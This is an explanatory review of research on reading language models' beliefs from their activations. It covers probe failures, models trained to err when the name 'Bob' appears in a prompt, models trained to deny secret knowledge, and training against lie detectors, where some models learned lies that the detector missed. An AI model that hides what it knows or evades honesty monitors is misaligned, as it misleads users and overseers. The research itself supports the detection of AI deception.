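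For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good readout would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and the political claims scores in between. They measured relative confidence as

$$C = \frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

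$G$ stands for the scores on arithmetic and $P$ for the scores on political claims. Var is the variance, which measures how widely scores are spread, and $\mu$ is the average. If the arithmetic scores are all $+1$ or $-1$ and the political scores are all 0, $C$ is 100%. If the political scores are also split between $+1$ and $-1$, $C$ is 50%.

No method that worked without labels from the task itself reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. Even at 60%, if both sets of scores had the same average, the political scores would be spread about 82% as widely as the arithmetic scores, so the methods' scores showed nearly as much confidence about political values as about arithmetic.

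Contrast-consistent search failed because it mostly learned to distinguish arithmetic questions from political ones. Repeated few-shot labelling, in which a model uses its own earlier labels as examples, ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. A developer who didn't know that the political questions lacked factual answers might have mistaken this result for a discovery.

### What combining methods achieved

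Canavan and colleagues trained some probes on two losses at once, the unsupervised loss on the hard task and an ordinary loss on labelled number comparisons. They hoped each loss would make up for the other's faults. The unsupervised loss was meant to favour features that matter in the hard task, and the labelled one to exclude features that have nothing to do with truth.

They also combined up to 256 probes into an ensemble by taking a weighted total of their scores. In one version, each new probe got a positive weight if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and a negative weight otherwise. In another, probes that did better on the number comparisons got more weight.

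Some combinations did better than single methods, but none was reliable. Of these, only the ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations avoided following political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, and they still followed toxicity on the news comments. A developer with only unlabelled data would have had no reason to expect the method to work on one dataset and fail on the other.

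These tests don't rule out better methods, since they left out those that fine-tune the whole model, and current models may represent truth more clearly than Llama 3.1 did. Mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. But the results show that high accuracy on the usual tests is weak evidence of how a readout will behave on messier data.

### Models with planted errors

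A more direct way to test a readout is to create a model that gives wrong answers even though its developers know it can give right ones. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so the model should call "23 + 45 = 78" false for Alice and true for Bob. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob instead answers whether it lies east of Greenwich.

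The researchers trained 96 such models, using eight base models and 12 kinds of question. They trained a probe on prompts with Alice and tested it on prompts with Bob. In the training prompts, the correct answer always matched the model's output, so the probe could learn to track either, and testing it on Bob's prompts shows which one it learned.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of a gap in AUROC each probe recovered. The gap runs from the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers up to that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. It was trained on pairs of statements like those in contrast-consistent search, but with the correct answers supplied.

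In a harder test, the probe was trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, so the test questions were harder and the model was also untruthful. The best probe still recovered 75% of the gap between AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, reaching 0.79.

| Method | Trained on | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best labelled probe | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
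| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Direction of greatest variation | All questions | 36% |

Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because developers can train them directly on questions nobody can label, but doing so made them much worse here. Contrast-consistent search did have the useful property of rarely switching to predicting the model's output. When it did well on Alice's questions, it usually did well on Bob's too.

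The labelled probes' results depended more on where in the network researchers placed them. Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the correct answer, while some in the later layers followed whatever the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training questions as it did at the best layer. A developer could apply this rule without knowing the answers to Bob's questions.

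They also tried to detect when the model's output was unreliable, without having to find the right answer. They recorded the pattern of probe values across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new patterns departed from it. The size of the departure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The method worked almost perfectly where Bob's behaviour was very different from Alice's and less well where the model had barely learned to imitate Bob, which suggests it wasn't just detecting the name.

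These results are encouraging, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The models were trained to make the mistake when one name appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the other did. Wen and colleagues found that a probe that works on deliberately triggered flaws can fail on misleading answers that arise unintentionally. The best probe also recovered somewhat less of the gap when the training that planted the errors adjusted all of a model's weights instead of making a small set of changes.

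The test also can't rule out a human simulator, since an informed person would give Alice's answers too.

### How do researchers know what a model believes?

Testing a readout of belief requires some independent evidence of what the model believes. Newer experiments get it in different ways.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, train secret knowledge into language models. One of their models behaves as if it knows that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another model, acting as an auditor, tries to work out the secret using various techniques. The most effective ones involved writing the beginning of the secretive model's reply and letting it continue, without looking at activations. This often led the model to reveal what it would otherwise deny. Methods that read activations should therefore be compared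 with simple ways of asking, and the researchers have released their models so that others can do this.

Training a claim into a model doesn't guarantee that the model believes it in every sense. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts that ordinary probes classified as true. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and trained a probe specifically to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probe identified most of the falsehoods from the model's activations, although the model used many of them in its work. Whether the model believed them depends on which of these signs counts as belief. Training the stricter probe also required knowing which facts were false, so developers couldn't train it on questions they can't answer.

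Other researchers establish what a model believes by questioning it when it has no obvious reason to lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten. It then adds a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer, samples up to 16 replies to each hinted question, and looks for cases where the model sometimes keeps its answer and sometimes switches. Both kinds of reply come from the same hinted prompt, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting the hint. A person reading a reply also can't tell whether the model believes it.

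This design assumes that the hint changes what the model says but not what it believes. However, a hint can also be evidence. If it persuades the model to switch answers, the researchers will label a sincere answer as deceptive and mark a perfect readout of the model's current belief as wrong.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers check for consistency using five answers to each question, then have the model play a character who rejects the facts and test whether probes still recover the default belief. They discard every question the assistant gets wrong, because they want to study knowledge the model clearly has. This makes the labels reliable but leaves only true beliefs, so a probe that detects generally accepted facts would also pass the test.

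A different check looks at what models do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for the probability of some outcome and, in a separate conversation, asks it to choose an action. If the stated probability captures everything the model knows about the outcome, then its choice should add no further information:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = P(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

Here $\theta$ is 1 if the outcome occurs, $p$ is the stated probability, and $a$ is the action. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease but recommends treatment for only 100 of them. If 45 of those 100 have the disease and only 15 of the others do, the model's choices reflected information that its stated probabilities left out.

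The same test would work for probabilities from a probe. It can expose a readout that misses part of what guides a model's behaviour, even when the stated probabilities are accurate on average, as they are here. But researchers can apply it only if they eventually learn who had the disease. A pass also wouldn't show that the readout was right about the world, since a model's statements and actions could reflect the same lack of information.

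### When the readout becomes a training signal

All these tests measure a readout on a model that has not been trained against it. If developers reward a model when a readout classifies its answers as honest, the model may become more honest, but it may also learn to produce false answers that the readout misses. Training on human approval has the same problem, since a model may learn to produce false answers that evaluators miss.

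Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied an indirect version of this. They trained a lie detector on a model's activations, using a small set of replies with reliable labels, then used it to help label a much larger set. In their simulation, labellers preferred a false reply to a true one unless the detector flagged the false one as a lie.

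Some of the trained models became mostly honest, while others went on deceiving in ways that the detector missed. The outcome depended on three features of the training:

- **The detector's accuracy.** If it catches nearly all lies, the model has few examples from which to learn that lying pays.
- **Exploration.** A model that writes many replies of its own and gets a score for each can discover which lies succeed. A model that learns from a fixed set of replies has much less opportunity to do so.
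- **The penalty for change.** A strong penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model also keeps the trained model closer to honesty.

These results are evidence that training on a readout doesn't always ruin it. Such training still isn't safe, because the incentive to deceive remains whenever the detector can miss a lie. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

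The experiment was also simpler than real training. It used one dataset, simulated labellers and models that already had some honesty training. A reply counted as deceptive only if it contradicted information in the conversation, so the researchers could always tell whether the model had lied. This let them measure how accurate the detector was and how honest the model became. On questions too hard for people, developers could measure neither, so they wouldn't know which of the two outcomes they were getting.

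### Failures that nobody notices

The same difficulty affects readouts that developers never use in training. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Developers might find that the method does well on arithmetic, then apply it to records of what the systems did, for which they have no correct labels. If the method had learned to detect the length of a record instead of a crime, it would still give every record a confident score, and the developers might not find out until something went badly wrong.

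Some checks can expose a faulty readout without an answer key. Developers can train it several times from different starting points or reword the prompts. If the results disagree, at least one must be wrong. They can also add an irrelevant opinion to the data and check whether the answers change. But probes can all pick up the same wrong feature, as they did with Alice's verdicts, and developers can add only the distractions they think of. Canavan and colleagues say their own datasets share this limit, since real tasks may cause problems that no existing test includes.

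Developers can also mix in questions with known answers. This would expose a readout that tracks length or political leaning on every question, but not one that tracks what experts would say.
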